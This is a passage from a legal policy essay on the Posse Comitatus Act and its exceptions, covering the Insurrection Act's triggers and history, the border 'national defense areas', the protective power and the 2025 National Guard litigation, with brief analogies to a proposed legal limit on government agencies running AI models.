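OLC did refuse to read a 2015 law as permission for soldiers to make arrests or searches. The law let the Secretary provide "assistance" to CBP to secure the southern border, and two district judges had suggested that this was an express exception to the Act. OLC agreed that the law covered the surveillance in their cases, which it specifically mentioned. But OLC reasoned that Congress speaks plainly when it wants to lift the Act's restrictions, and that the general word "assistance" was not plain enough.

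OLC's 2021 opinion cited its earlier approvals of military drug-sniffing dogs, help with monitoring wiretaps, and a military crew to fly surveillance equipment for the FBI. Each approval was a modest step. Similar steps could gradually weaken a ban on "running" an AI model. An agency's lawyers might sensibly decide that sending a few test prompts to a repaired server does not count as running the model, and later cite that decision to justify a much longer series of prompts. The ban's drafters would do better to define "running" themselves.

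### Surplus weapons, task forces and a death in Texas

Besides lending equipment to the police, the Defense Department may use another statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2576a, to give them property it no longer needs, from office furniture to rifles and mine-resistant trucks. Since the 1990s it has transferred items that originally cost more than $7 billion. It keeps legal ownership of the weapons and armored vehicles, but police departments can hold them for years. President Obama restricted some of these transfers in 2015, and President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017.

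The military's role on the border also grew. In 1989 the Defense Department set up Joint Task Force 6 at Fort Bliss, Texas, to coordinate its help to drug agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Congress Moves to Expand Military Involvement in Law Enforcement* (1999) warned that a "little-noticed provision" of a defense bill would widen the military's part in policing again. The defense law that Congress passed that autumn allowed the military, for five years, to help civil authorities respond to terrorism.

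In 2003 Congress let counterdrug task forces use their counterdrug funds to support work against terrorism as well, and it later added organized crime. It has extended this authority through fiscal year 2027. The Secretary of Defense must find that this additional support relates significantly to fighting drugs, but may waive that condition.

On May 20, 1997, four Marines working for Joint Task Force 6 were watching a suspected smuggling route near Redford, Texas, for the Border Patrol. They were armed, camouflaged and hidden. Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old high school student, was herding his family's goats nearby and carrying a .22 rifle. The Marines said that he fired in their direction. They followed him for about 20 minutes before their leader, Corporal Clemente Banuelos, shot and killed him. Banuelos said afterwards that Hernández had been raising the rifle toward another Marine.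 Grand juries declined to indict Banuelos, and the government paid the family $1.9 million.

The Marines had been sent to watch and report, which is the kind of reconnaissance Congress had authorized, not to search or arrest anyone. Their permission to shoot came from the ordinary right of self-defense. The drafters of the 1981 law had considered self-defense, but in a different setting. Vladeck's *159. The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"* quotes the House report's assurance that an Air Force pilot on an authorized mission could still fend off a drug smuggler's attack. A teenager who probably did not know the Marines were there is a much harder case, and the ban on direct participation did not prevent it.

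After the killing, the Pentagon suspended armed ground patrols on the border and later required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense to approve such missions. Congress left ground reconnaissance on the list of permitted help, where it remains in § 284. The Instruction lets soldiers operate equipment only where a confrontation is unlikely, but it exempts counternarcotics, so this condition would not formally cover a similar mission today. For AI, this is a reason to control the risks of permitted help separately, because an agency's engineer could damage a model or expose its weights during a repair without using the model for the agency's purposes.

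### What help does to the police

Military help can also change the police even when soldiers obey the law. Section 284 allows the military to upgrade police equipment, including software, to make it compatible with military equipment. It also allows shared computer networks for "improved integration" of the police, the active-duty military and the National Guard. A police department that accepts enough of this help may come to depend on the military for repairs, data and training. The Defense Department seems to see some danger here, since it applies separate rules to teaching the police sniper skills, urban warfare or close-quarters combat.

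It is uncertain whether surplus equipment makes the police more violent. Casey Delehanty and colleagues found in 2017 that police in four states killed more people in counties that had received more of it, but police who expect more violence may also ask for more equipment. Kenneth Lowande studied the Obama administration's recall of some items and reported in 2021 that losing them had little detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety. That suggests the equipment may do less good than its supporters claim, but it doesn't settle whether the equipment does harm.

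Dependence is probably the greater concern for AI. A developer that builds its defenses around an agency's software, threat reports and staff could still formally refuse to let the agency use its model, and the agency might never threaten to withdraw its help. But the developer's managers would know that they could not easily replace that help, and they might agree to requests they would have refused before they relied on it.

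## The Insurrection Act exception

The Insurrection Act, sections 251 to 255 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, is by far the broadest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the president use troops to put down uprisings and enforce the law. Once the president invokes it, soldiers may make the arrests and searches that the Defense Department's rules otherwise forbid.

Congress left these powers in place when it passed the ban in June 1878, and President Hayes used them that October in the Lincoln County War, an armed feud in New Mexico. *An Army Turned Inward* (Goitein and Nunn 2023), a reform proposal by two Brennan Center lawyers, notes that soldiers were already in the area and that Hayes's proclamation gave them extra authority. The exception limits how much the ban can restrain the government, and an emergency clause would limit an AI rule in the same way.

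### The four triggers

The Act describes four situations, or triggers, in which a president may invoke it.

| Section | What must be happening | Who decides | Must the state agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | The state's legislature asks for help, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet; the president then chooses whether to send it | Yes |
| 252 | Obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law in a state through the courts | The president, who need only "consider" that this is so | No |
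| 253(1) | Violence or conspiracy deprives a group of people of a constitutional right, and the state cannot or will not protect them | The president, though the text does not make the president's opinion the test | No |
| 253(2) | Violence or conspiracy "opposes or obstructs" federal law, or impedes justice under it | The president, again without making the president's opinion the test | No |

Only § 251 requires somebody outside the federal government to act first. Under § 252, the president must consider it "impracticable" to enforce the law "by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings", and Congress defined neither term. If the ordinary course includes everything that marshals and FBI agents can do, a president would have to wait until they were overwhelmed, but if it means only court orders, the president could act much sooner.

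Section 253(2) is the broadest trigger. It applies whenever a "conspiracy" opposes a federal law, even if the courts are open and the police are in full control. Goitein and Nunn point out that, read literally, it would let a president send the 82nd Airborne Division against two people plotting to intimidate a witness in a federal trial. They think that unlikely and worry more about a president who treats a march without a permit as an "unlawful combination" because the marchers oppose an executive order.

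George Mason warned Virginia's ratifying convention that a "meeting of three or four persons might be called an insurrection", and a judge quoted him in a National Guard case before the Ninth Circuit (2025). The magazine Reason (2026) observed that if the Insurrection Act covers nearly any disorder, it is hard to see what remains of the Posse Comitatus Act.

Section 253 also sets only loose limits on whom the president may use. It allows the militia, the armed forces or "any other means". On January 6, 2021, members of the Oath Keepers, an armed far-right group, checked their phones for word that President Trump had drafted them under the Insurrection Act. They had a textual argument, since federal law defines the militia to include most able-bodied men from 17 to 44. Goitein and Nunn doubt that anyone can read the section so literally, but they also find it difficult to say where its limits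 are.

Whichever trigger a president relies on, § 254 requires a proclamation that orders the insurgents to disperse and go home within a set time. The president need not give a reason or name the trigger in the proclamation, and may issue it as the troops move, which gives a crowd little chance to obey.

The Act requires no other procedure. It sets no end date for a deployment, and the president need not get Congress's approval, report the deployment, or try civilian forces first. It also provides no process for a governor or a protester to challenge an invocation in court. To stop a deployment, Congress would have to pass a new law, almost certainly over the president's veto.

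*The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) stresses that the troops must still obey the Constitution and other laws. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court held that judges may decide whether soldiers have overstepped the limits of military discretion. A court could therefore rule that soldiers searched a house illegally, even if it refused to consider whether they should have been in the city.

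### How the safeguards disappeared

Congress passed the first version of the Insurrection Act in 1792, with much stricter limits on using the militia to enforce the law. A federal judge first had to certify that the militia was needed, and the president had to order the lawbreakers to disperse before sending it. While Congress was in session, the president could call up only the affected state's own militia. The deployment ended 30 days after the start of Congress's next session unless Congress extended it. The statute itself expired after three years.

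The judge's certificate and the time limit did not apply when the president was repelling an invasion or when a state had asked for help against an insurrection. Goitein and Nunn infer that the founders were especially wary of soldiers doing police work.

President Washington used the law in 1794 against the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising in western Pennsylvania over a tax on liquor, and followed every requirement. In 1795 Congress made the law permanent and dropped the requirement for a judge's certificate, which removed a check on later presidents. Democracy's *The Most Dangerous Law in America* attributes the change to Washington's exemplary conduct, which persuaded Congress that it had less to fear from the executive.

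The 1795 law also let presidents send troops and issue the order to disperse at the same time. In 1807, Congress let presidents use the regular Army too. In 1861, at the start of the Civil War, it doubled the time limit to 60 days and let the president decide whether civilian enforcement had become impracticable. In 1871, after two weaker laws had failed to stop the Ku Klux Klan, it passed what is now § 253. Congress dropped the time limit in 1874, when officials gathered the provisions into a single code.

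Most of these changes were made in response to a real emergency, and Congress did not restore the old limits afterwards. The one partial exception began in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, when Congress let the president use troops to restore order after a natural disaster, an epidemic, a terrorist attack or some "other condition" if a state could no longer keep order itself. Governors objected, and Congress repealed the change in January 2008. The repeal also removed a requirement, added in 2006, that the president notify Congress and update it every 14 days, so the Act once again required no reports.

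### From Little Rock to Los Angeles

Goitein and Nunn count 40 presidential proclamations under the Insurrection Act and its predecessors, issued in 30 crises. Abraham Lincoln's invocation lasted more than five years. Invocations since the 1960s have averaged between eight and eleven days. Sometimes the threat of troops ended the trouble before any arrived.

The Insurrection Act has a mixed record. Ulysses Grant used it against the Klan, and Grover Cleveland used it to protect Chinese immigrants from white mobs in Washington Territory. Cleveland also sent troops to break the Pullman railroad strike. Of the four presidents who used the Act in labor disputes, only Woodrow Wilson, in Colorado, did not take the employers' side.

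The best-known use of the Act was at Little Rock, Arkansas, in September 1957. A federal court had ordered Central High School to admit Black students, and Governor Orval Faubus had used the state's National Guard to keep them out. President Eisenhower invoked the Act, sent in the 101st Airborne Division and federalized the Arkansas Guard. Federalizing the Guard gave Eisenhower more troops and meant Faubus could no longer order it to block the students. Eisenhower could not have done any of this if the Act had required the state's consent. The 1792 requirement for a judge's certificate might not have stopped him, since a federal judge had already ruled and the state was defying the order.

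The Insurrection Act was last used in 1992, when riots broke out in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. California's governor asked for help, and President George H.W. Bush sent soldiers and Marines. Some of the Marines went with police officers to a house where someone had reported a domestic dispute. Someone fired birdshot at the officers when they reached the door, and one of them shouted "Cover me". The officer wanted the Marines to stand guard, but they took it as a request to open fire and riddled the house with bullets. Although the deployment was lawful and the state had requested it, the Marines still lacked police training.

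Goitein and Nunn give two reasons why no president had used the Act in the three decades after that. The country now has about a million full-time state and local police officers and more than 130,000 federal ones, so local forces seldom need soldiers. Sending soldiers has also become unpopular.

In June 2020 Trump seriously considered invoking the Insurrection Act against the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed this, which made it politically very difficult, and news reports later cited his opposition as one reason Trump fired him. Esper was the main obstacle in 2020, but the Act doesn't require the defense secretary's agreement, and the president could dismiss him.

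### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The Supreme Court's leading decision on the question, *Martin v. Mott* (1827), arose from President Madison's call for militia during the War of 1812. Jacob Mott, a New York farmer, ignored the call, and a court-martial fined him. A deputy marshal named Martin seized Mott's mare to cover the fine. Mott sued to get her back, arguing that Madison's call was invalid.

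Justice Joseph Story ruled against Mott. Story wrote that the authority to decide whether an emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President", whose decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". The usual reading is that judges may not second-guess a president who calls out troops under the 1795 law or its successors.

*Martin v. Mott Enters the Stage*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, also sets out a narrower reading. Story had asked whether every officer and militiaman could decide the matter personally, so his answer may apply only to people in the president's chain of command. But the essay finds good evidence for the broad reading too. When Story discussed the danger that a president might abuse the power, he named frequent elections and the "watchfulness" of Congress as remedies, but not the courts.

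Later cases do not settle the matter. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court read *Mott* broadly while declining to decide which of Rhode Island's two rival governments was lawful. *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* (Croner, 2026) argues that this adds little because President Tyler never called out the militia there. Croner, a former NSA litigator, also notes that *Mott* arose from a foreign invasion, whereas the modern Insurrection Act covers only domestic unrest.

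*Sterling* is ambiguous too. The Supreme Court linked a governor's discretion to measures "conceived in good faith", and some lawyers read this as an exception for presidents who act in bad faith. But Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* points out that the Court, in the same opinion, called the governor's decision that an emergency existed "conclusive".

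In 2025, Trump used a different statute, 10 U.S.C. § 12406, to federalize the National Guard, which made these precedents urgent. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2025) argued in a brief that *Mott* does not rule out judicial review of such an order. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Ninth Circuits agreed that they could review it, though they owed the president a "great level of deference". The Ninth Circuit asked whether the president had made a "colorable assessment of the facts and law", meaning one that is at least plausible. The Seventh Circuit gave the president no deference on the meaning of words such as "rebellion", and wrote that "political opposition is not rebellion". That December, the Supreme Court decided the Seventh Circuit case, which concerned Chicago, on another ground and left the question of review open.

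Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, thinks even the appeals courts conceded too much. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (Braver 2026) agrees with the Ninth Circuit's October 2026 ruling against the Los Angeles deployment but rejects its "highly deferential" approach. The abstract of Braver's longer article, reprinted in Reason's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026), gives the argument, which depends mostly on one word.

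Of the Act's four triggers, only the one in § 252 includes the word "considers". Congress added it in 1861 to settle a controversy over whether the president could use force against the seceding states. Elsewhere in the Act, the word applies only to how many troops the president uses or which measures the president takes. Braver concludes that § 252 is the only section under which courts owe the president substantial deference on whether a trigger exists. Judicial review matters most under § 253, because no other institution has to act before the president does. Section 251 requires a request from the state, and Braver reads § 252 to require that people be obstructing a court order, warrant or similar process, unless the courts themselves have collapsed.

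*Mott* is a problem for Braver because the 1795 law did not contain "considers" either, and Story still found that it made the president the only judge. Braver's best reply is probably that Congress would have had little reason to add the word in 1861 if everyone had thought *Mott* already covered domestic uprisings. That is a good argument about what Congress believed, but the Supreme Court would still have to narrow a precedent almost two centuries old.

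If Braver is right, a president would have to choose between § 252 and § 253(2), each of which has a drawback. Judges would mostly accept the president's account of events under § 252, but that section would apply only if there were court process that could not be enforced. Almost any obstruction would qualify under § 253(2), but the government would have to prove that it occurred.

In *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, Braver and Desai (2026) argue from the Act's drafting history that it places substantial limits on the president. Part of that history supports a narrow reading of § 253(2). The 1871 law covered "any such" insurrection or conspiracy that obstructed federal law, and "such" could refer back to those that deprived people of their rights. When Congress reorganized the code in 1956, it split the sentence into two numbered parts and dropped "such."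 Goitein and Nunn say that the reorganization changed the section's meaning, and that almost no record survives to show whether Congress intended this. Judges might reasonably hesitate to conclude that what may have been an editing decision gave the president such a broad power.

How much courts defer to the president may matter less than this debate suggests. Two trial judges in the 2025 National Guard cases deferred to the president and still ruled against the government. A president with weak evidence could lose under almost any standard except complete immunity from review, which the government claimed *Mott* provides.

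### Threats in 2025 and 2026

In November 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, Stephen Miller, now a senior White House aide, said that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act at the Mexican border so that troops could apprehend migrants, according to the New York Times. By October 2025, *Stephen Miller Leading the Charge on Sinister Martial Law Moves* (Vaillancourt, 2025) was reporting that the administration had been deliberating over whether to invoke the Act. Reason's *Trump Won't Invoke the Insurrection Act* (2025) described it as a fallback that Trump would not need as long as courts let the National Guard deployments continue.

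The Supreme Court's December ruling blocked the Chicago deployment and so removed much of that reason to wait. In a separate opinion quoted in *Insurrection Limits* (Hodge and Ghaith, 2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act. He added that the ruling could cause the president to use the regular military more than the National Guard to protect federal personnel and property. In June 2026 Croner warned that Trump might invoke the Act to send troops to polling places in the November elections.

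As of early December 2026, Trump does not appear to have invoked the Insurrection Act. Braver, writing six days after the elections, still treated a court battle over the Act as something to prepare for. The last invocation therefore seems to have been in 1992, and the gap since then is the longest in the law's history. But a governor or a protest organizer may back down merely because troops might come, and no judge can review a deployment that never happens.

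### Whether to narrow it

The American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges of varied politics, criticized the Act in 2024 for "vague triggers" and insufficient checks. The most detailed proposal for replacing it is Goitein and Nunn's. They would restore something like the limits of 1792 and add others:

- Troops would be a last resort. Obstruction of federal law by private people would justify them only if it immediately threatened public safety and civilian forces could not cope.
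- The proclamation would have to name the trigger. Within four hours, the president, the defense secretary and the attorney general would send Congress a signed report on the reasons for the deployment and its size, mission and expected length.
- The authority would lapse after seven days unless Congress approved it. Any member could force a vote, and each approval would last 14 days.
- States, cities and people with a credible fear of injury could sue. Judges would uphold the president's decision if a reasonable person could accept the evidence for it, and appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court.

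Goitein and Nunn chose a seven-day limit because recent deployments have been so short that, under a longer limit, a president could begin and end an improper deployment before Congress had to vote. They expect some lawyers to object that Congress cannot make a president's order depend on the signatures of cabinet officials, but reply that a missing signature would at least warn Congress that something was wrong. The warning would be weaker if the president had chosen both officials for their loyalty.

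*Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord 2026) proposes one modern statute for all domestic use of the military, with enforceable limits and judicial review. This has an advantage over a reformed Insurrection Act, because a president who found one law too demanding could not turn to a looser one. Trump did roughly the reverse in 2025, when he used § 12406 and kept the Insurrection Act in reserve.

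Fishman (2025), in *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act*, argues for leaving the president's discretion alone. Writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, Fishman calls the Act a force for good and points to the freed slaves, Chinese immigrants and Black schoolchildren whom presidents used it to protect. Opponents of the 1871 law predicted despotism, but American democracy has survived the century and a half since. Fishman also quotes present-day critics, including Goitein and Nunn, on how few limits the Act contains, as evidence that presidents really do have that much power. This is a risk for reformers, because the more convincingly they warn Congress of the danger, the more they help the government's lawyers in court.

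The Act's history of protecting civil rights is Fishman's strongest point, and Goitein and Nunn accept it. Their plan keeps § 253(1), the civil rights trigger, almost word for word. The argument from survival is weaker. Presidents have mostly restrained themselves, and in 2020 restraint took a cabinet member's public dissent, so the record is little evidence of how the Act would work under an unrestrained president.

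Fishman's main example also suggests that the triggers are too loose. Fishman argues that smuggling cartels and the million or more people who have evaded deportation orders already satisfy both § 252 and § 253(2). But those conditions have lasted for years, and the Act has no time limit. If they count as an emergency, a president could keep soldiers enforcing immigration law indefinitely.

A better argument for presidential discretion, which goes back to Story, is that emergencies move quickly, a president has information that judges lack, and voters can remove a president but not a judge. Goitein and Nunn's plan partly answers this argument. It would let a president send troops before Congress votes, without limiting their number or weapons. The president would lose only the power to keep the troops in place if Congress does not approve or a court finds no reasonable basis for the emergency.

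## Ways around the line that need no emergency

A president who invokes the Insurrection Act is openly using soldiers to enforce the law. Since 2025 the Trump administration has mostly argued instead that the Posse Comitatus Act does not prohibit what it wants troops to do. It has made five main arguments, each of which leaves the ban on executing the laws in place but changes what the work is called, where it happens, or who does it.

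### Military purpose

Under the military purpose doctrine, soldiers do not violate the Act when they do something mainly for a military reason, even if it also helps the police. The Act's text contains no such rule. The earliest statement of the doctrine known to Mirasola (2026, *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*) is a 1977 Justice Department memorandum. But the idea that commanders may keep order on their own posts is much older. In 1837 the attorney general advised that the commander at the US Military Academy could act against anyone who obstructed its work.

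The doctrine is hard to dispute on a base, because a commander who had to wait for the sheriff to remove every intruder could hardly keep an arsenal safe. In *United States v. Banks* (1976), which is unrelated to the Wounded Knee trial of the same name, the Ninth Circuit rejected a civilian's complaint that military personnel had arrested him on a base for drug crimes.

Courts have accepted some work off base too. In *Applewhite v. U.S. Air Force* (1993), investigators ran a drug sting against an airman at an off-base apartment. They searched his civilian wife, who was also there, found drugs on her and took her to the base. They released her when the local police declined to take part. The Tenth Circuit held that stopping drug deals by service members was a military purpose, and that the investigators could reasonably hold the wife while they asked whether civilian authorities wanted the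 case.

In *United States v. Chon* (2000), civilians stole two flatbed trucks and spools of copper wire from a naval installation. Agents of NCIS, the naval investigative service that later broke the rules in *Dreyer*, interviewed people and carried out searches off base. The Ninth Circuit approved because the agents were protecting military equipment. Two years later, in *United States v. Hitchcock*, it also approved of military investigators watching a civilian who supplied drugs to a base and helping to search his home.

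### Turning border land into a base

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to set up "national defense areas" on federal land along the Mexican border. There are now six, in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. Existing bases run them, including Fort Huachuca, Fort Bliss, Joint Base San Antonio, the Marine Corps air station at Yuma and the naval air facility at El Centro. Some of the land came from the Interior Department and some from the agency that manages the boundary waters. According to Mirasola, soldiers have arrested hundreds of people for trespassing in these areas.

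A year later, the Defense Department's general counsel asked OLC about trespassers who get out of an area just before soldiers catch them. OLC answered on August 14, 2026, in *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026), that soldiers may follow and arrest them in the "immediate vicinity". The argument has five steps:

1. The government puts border land under military control, which makes it part of an installation.
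2. Entering an installation without permission is a federal crime, whoever the trespasser is.
3. Keeping order on an installation is a military purpose, so soldiers may arrest trespassers there. Separately, a 2015 statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2672, lets the Secretary of Defense designate military personnel to protect the department's property and make arrests.
4. *Applewhite*, *Chon* and *Hitchcock* show that a military purpose can also justify law enforcement off base.
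5. An arrest just outside the boundary serves the same purpose as one just inside it.

Someone who walks across the border may be committing an immigration offense, but soldiers have no general power to enforce immigration law. If the land belongs to a military base, the person is also trespassing on military property, and soldiers can enforce the law against that.

OLC left several questions open. It did not define "immediate vicinity" by distance, and it gave no opinion on arrests far away or long afterward. It assumed that the government had created the areas lawfully and that soldiers would have probable cause for each arrest. It also did not decide which official in the chain of command "uses" the troops, so if OLC is wrong, a prosecutor would have to work out whom to charge.

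Mirasola, a law professor who used to work for the Defense Department's general counsel, argues that the opinion is wrong on both grounds. Section 2672 mentions work outside military property only in passages about the department's civilian officers. OLC replied that those passages restrict where the Secretary may station soldiers and do not stop a soldier on guard duty from chasing an arsonist over the boundary. But the Act requires express permission, so Mirasola argues that Congress's failure to forbid the chase is not enough. OLC itself took that view in 2021, when it refused to read a law about "assistance" at the border as permission for arrests.

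The three court cases are also weaker support than OLC suggests. The target in *Applewhite* was an airman. In *Hitchcock* the Drug Enforcement Administration made the arrest, and in *Chon* the naval agents worked with the FBI. None of the cases involved soldiers who regularly pursued and arrested civilians on their own. Mirasola adds that OLC did not apply the courts' three tests this time, although it had applied all of them in 2021.

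The Federalist's *Trump's Use Of National Defense Resources To Protect The Border Is Legal* defends the policy as ordinary perimeter security. Nobody accused the Marines at Yuma of breaking the Act when they kept trespassers off their bombing range. The article also argues that the courts are an adequate check. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New Mexico dismissed trespassing charges against 98 people because the government could not prove they had any way of knowing they had entered a restricted area.

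The pursuit is easier to defend, since it would be odd if a saboteur could escape arrest by running a few yards. Making the land military is more doubtful. The Marines at Yuma needed their range for bombing practice, but Trump created the border areas under a directive for the military to take "a more direct role in securing our southern border", so the military received the land partly in order to guard it. Under Defense Department rules, the military purpose exception does not cover a "subterfuge" to avoid the Act.

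OLC acknowledged that some of the areas are mostly empty land with few signs. It argued that spies, terrorists or drug makers might use such land, and that § 2672 requires the Secretary to protect all of the department's property, whether or not each part has a military use. On that reasoning, the Act would not limit how much land the government could treat this way. OLC pointed to land law, the Constitution and future acts of Congress as the limits.

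Mirasola compares this with a 2001 OLC memorandum in which John Yoo argued that troops fighting terrorists inside the country would be protecting national security and therefore not executing the laws. In 2008 OLC disowned that conclusion as "far too general". The 2026 opinion covers much narrower facts, but like the 2001 memorandum, it relies on the government giving the military a civilian job and then describing that job as military.

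### The protective power

The protective power is the president's claimed power to use troops, without a statute, to protect federal property, personnel and functions. It would cover a courthouse or an immigration office as well as a military base. Goldsmith (2025) writes in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* that presidents have long used this power, but that its basis in the Constitution and in Supreme Court decisions is uncertain.

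The government does not usually claim that this power overrides the Act. In the litigation over the Los Angeles deployment, it argued that the troops were "protecting law enforcement" and not engaging in it. If a soldier who guards an immigration agent during an arrest is not executing the laws, the Act doesn't apply and the government needs no exception.

It has a good reason to argue this way, because the Act requires any constitutional exception to be "expressly" granted, and an inherent power is not. In the newsletter One First, Vladeck and a co-author write that they think this should settle whether the power can override the ban. They also quote the House committee that worked on the 1981 statute, which said "there are none" in a note on constitutional exceptions to the Act.

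In 1981, the House and Senate negotiators wrote that their new limit on direct participation did not affect the military's "inherent authority" to protect federal property. The House committee also listed threats to federal property among the situations in which statutes let troops act, but it cited an OLC letter and a court case for this instead of a statute. Vladeck and the co-author conclude that Congress considered genuine protection to be outside the ban.

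They would therefore let soldiers make an arrest only when it is necessary and incidental to protecting federal property or people. Soldiers posted outside a federal building could arrest someone who attacks it, but they could not go along on immigration raids. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court held that the president did not need a statute to assign a deputy marshal, David Neagle, to guard a Supreme Court justice. Neagle shot and killed an attacker. The two authors note that it would be strange if he had been allowed to shoot the man but not to arrest him. But Neagle was a civilian officer, so the decision supports using soldiers only indirectly.

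Lawyers also dispute whether Congress can limit the power at all. In his dissent from *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court's December 2025 ruling on Chicago, Justice Samuel Alito found it "puzzling" that the Act might restrict an inherent constitutional authority. Just Security's analysis of the ruling, also titled *Trump v. Illinois*, calls this a basic error. It cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Under *Youngstown*, Congress may limit a president's constitutional authority when acting within its own powers, and it has passed many laws about protecting federal buildings and staff.

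Alito has a partial answer in a later statute, where Congress said the Act is not a complete barrier when the president must use troops to respond promptly to "war, insurrection, or other serious emergency". That would help a president justify using troops against a sudden attack on a courthouse, but it would be much less help in justifying a guard mission that lasts for months.

OLC's early opinions on the protective power, excerpted in Just Security's *The "Unwilling or Unable" Test for Sending U.S. Military to American Streets*, also came with a condition. In 1967, before an antiwar demonstration at the Pentagon, OLC advised that the Act would not bar troops from protecting government property if civil authorities could not do it. A 1969 opinion on guarding embassies by William Rehnquist, then the head of OLC, seemed to drop this condition. Robert Jordan, the Army's general counsel, objected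 that civilian agencies had to come first. His objection persuaded Rehnquist, who admitted that the opinion was "hastily written" and in May 1970 replaced it with one that reserved troops for extraordinary circumstances.

### Federalizing the Guard against a state's wishes

Under 10 U.S.C. § 12406, the president may call the National Guard into federal service in case of invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump relied on the last ground on October 4, 2025, when he federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard over the state's objection. The next day the government federalized members of the Texas Guard and sent them to Chicago. They were to protect federal personnel and property, including an immigration center in nearby Broadview where protests had sometimes turned violent.

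The Act normally applies to the Guard when it is in federal service. But § 12406 also lets the president call up the Guard to "execute" federal laws, so one can argue that the section is an express exception to the Act. The government could also say, as it did in Los Angeles, that the troops would only protect others.

At first both sides took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers, such as immigration agents. Only the trial judge, April Perry, disagreed, having found historical sources in which the phrase meant full-time soldiers rather than part-time militia. Congress passed the law in 1908, when state militias had a reputation for poor discipline, so turning to the regular Army first would have seemed sensible. Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, supported this reading in a brief, and the Supreme Court asked both sides to respond.

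On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to leave Perry's order against the deployment in place. Five justices reasoned that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, so a president can use this part of § 12406 only when unable to execute the laws with the regular military. That condition makes sense only where the regular military could lawfully execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids. So, they concluded, a president probably needs some other authority that lifts the ban first.

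The government cited the protective power, but this conflicted with its own argument about the Act. It had said that protecting federal property and personnel was not executing the laws, so the Act did not bar troops from doing it. Yet § 12406 allows a call-up in order to "execute" the laws. The five justices saw no good reason to treat protection as execution under § 12406 if it was not execution under the Act.

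In this case the Act constrained a president even though no one was prosecuted under it, because the justices used it to interpret a different statute. This precedent is encouraging for AI. An agency that tells one court it is not "running" a model might find it harder to rely on a power to run models elsewhere, but only if the two laws use the same word and a court gets to compare them.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have ruled only that Trump had not yet determined that the regular military was unable to do the job. He worried about a mob gathering outside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia while regular troops are too far away to help. Under the majority's reasoning, the president presumably could not use § 12406 to bring in the Guard. The example is less alarming because a president could still invoke the Insurrection Act if its conditions were met.

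Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, first objected that Illinois had given up the argument on which it won. He also thought a president could be "unable" to use the military because the law forbids it, just as someone with a suspended license is unable to drive to work. He found it odd that, on the majority's reading, Guard members might arrest immigrants but not protect the agents who normally make those arrests. He stressed that more than 30 federal officers had been injured by early October and that local police had sometimes refused to help.

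The suspended license is a good example of how people use the word "unable". But Alito's reading, which counts the Act's ban on using soldiers as inability, would strangely make that ban a reason to call up more soldiers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch also dissented, but declined to answer most of the legal questions because the briefing was so limited. He asked when, if ever, the Constitution lets the federal government use professional soldiers for domestic law enforcement. Goldsmith was also unsure of the right answer, and the majority called its conclusions only "likely".

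After the ruling, Trump said he would withdraw the federalized Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland for the time being. The majority took no position on whether the protective power exists, so the government could still invoke it to send regular troops. But Just Security notes that the government had told the Supreme Court that regular soldiers were poorly suited to this work. The government wrote that their job was to win wars with lethal force and that sending them to Chicago could "significantly impede" immigration enforcement. Those statements would make it somewhat harder to justify sending them later.

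### Guard troops outside federal service

A president might not need to federalize the Guard if a friendly governor will provide it. Under title 32 of the U.S. Code, the federal government can pay for a Guard mission while the governor stays in command. The Act doesn't cover troops in this status, so they may help the police. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a governor answers to the state's voters and can bring the troops home.

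This defense is weaker when governors send troops outside their own states. In August 2025 Trump deployed the Guard in Washington, D.C., on a crime-fighting mission. The city has no governor, and the president commands its Guard. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *National Guard Ruling* (2025) records that units also came from states including South Carolina, West Virginia, Ohio and Louisiana. The force reached about 5,000 in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). Its members have patrolled neighborhoods, supported arrest operations and helped with cleanups.

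The city sued under several laws, including the Act and the Home Rule Act of 1973, which gives it limited self-government. States United's *District of Columbia v. Trump* explains the city's argument that the visiting troops are under their governors in name only and that the administration controls them. If a court accepted this, it would have to decide whether the Act depends on a soldier's formal status or on who actually gives the orders. VanSickle looked at actual orders when he decided that the colonel at Wounded Knee was only an adviser.

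On November 20, 2025, Judge Jia Cobb ruled for the city. She accepted that the president may protect federal functions and property, but found that he could not use the city's Guard for general crime control as he saw fit, or bring in other states' troops for it. She concluded that the deployment intruded on local officials' authority over law enforcement. She delayed her order to let the government appeal.

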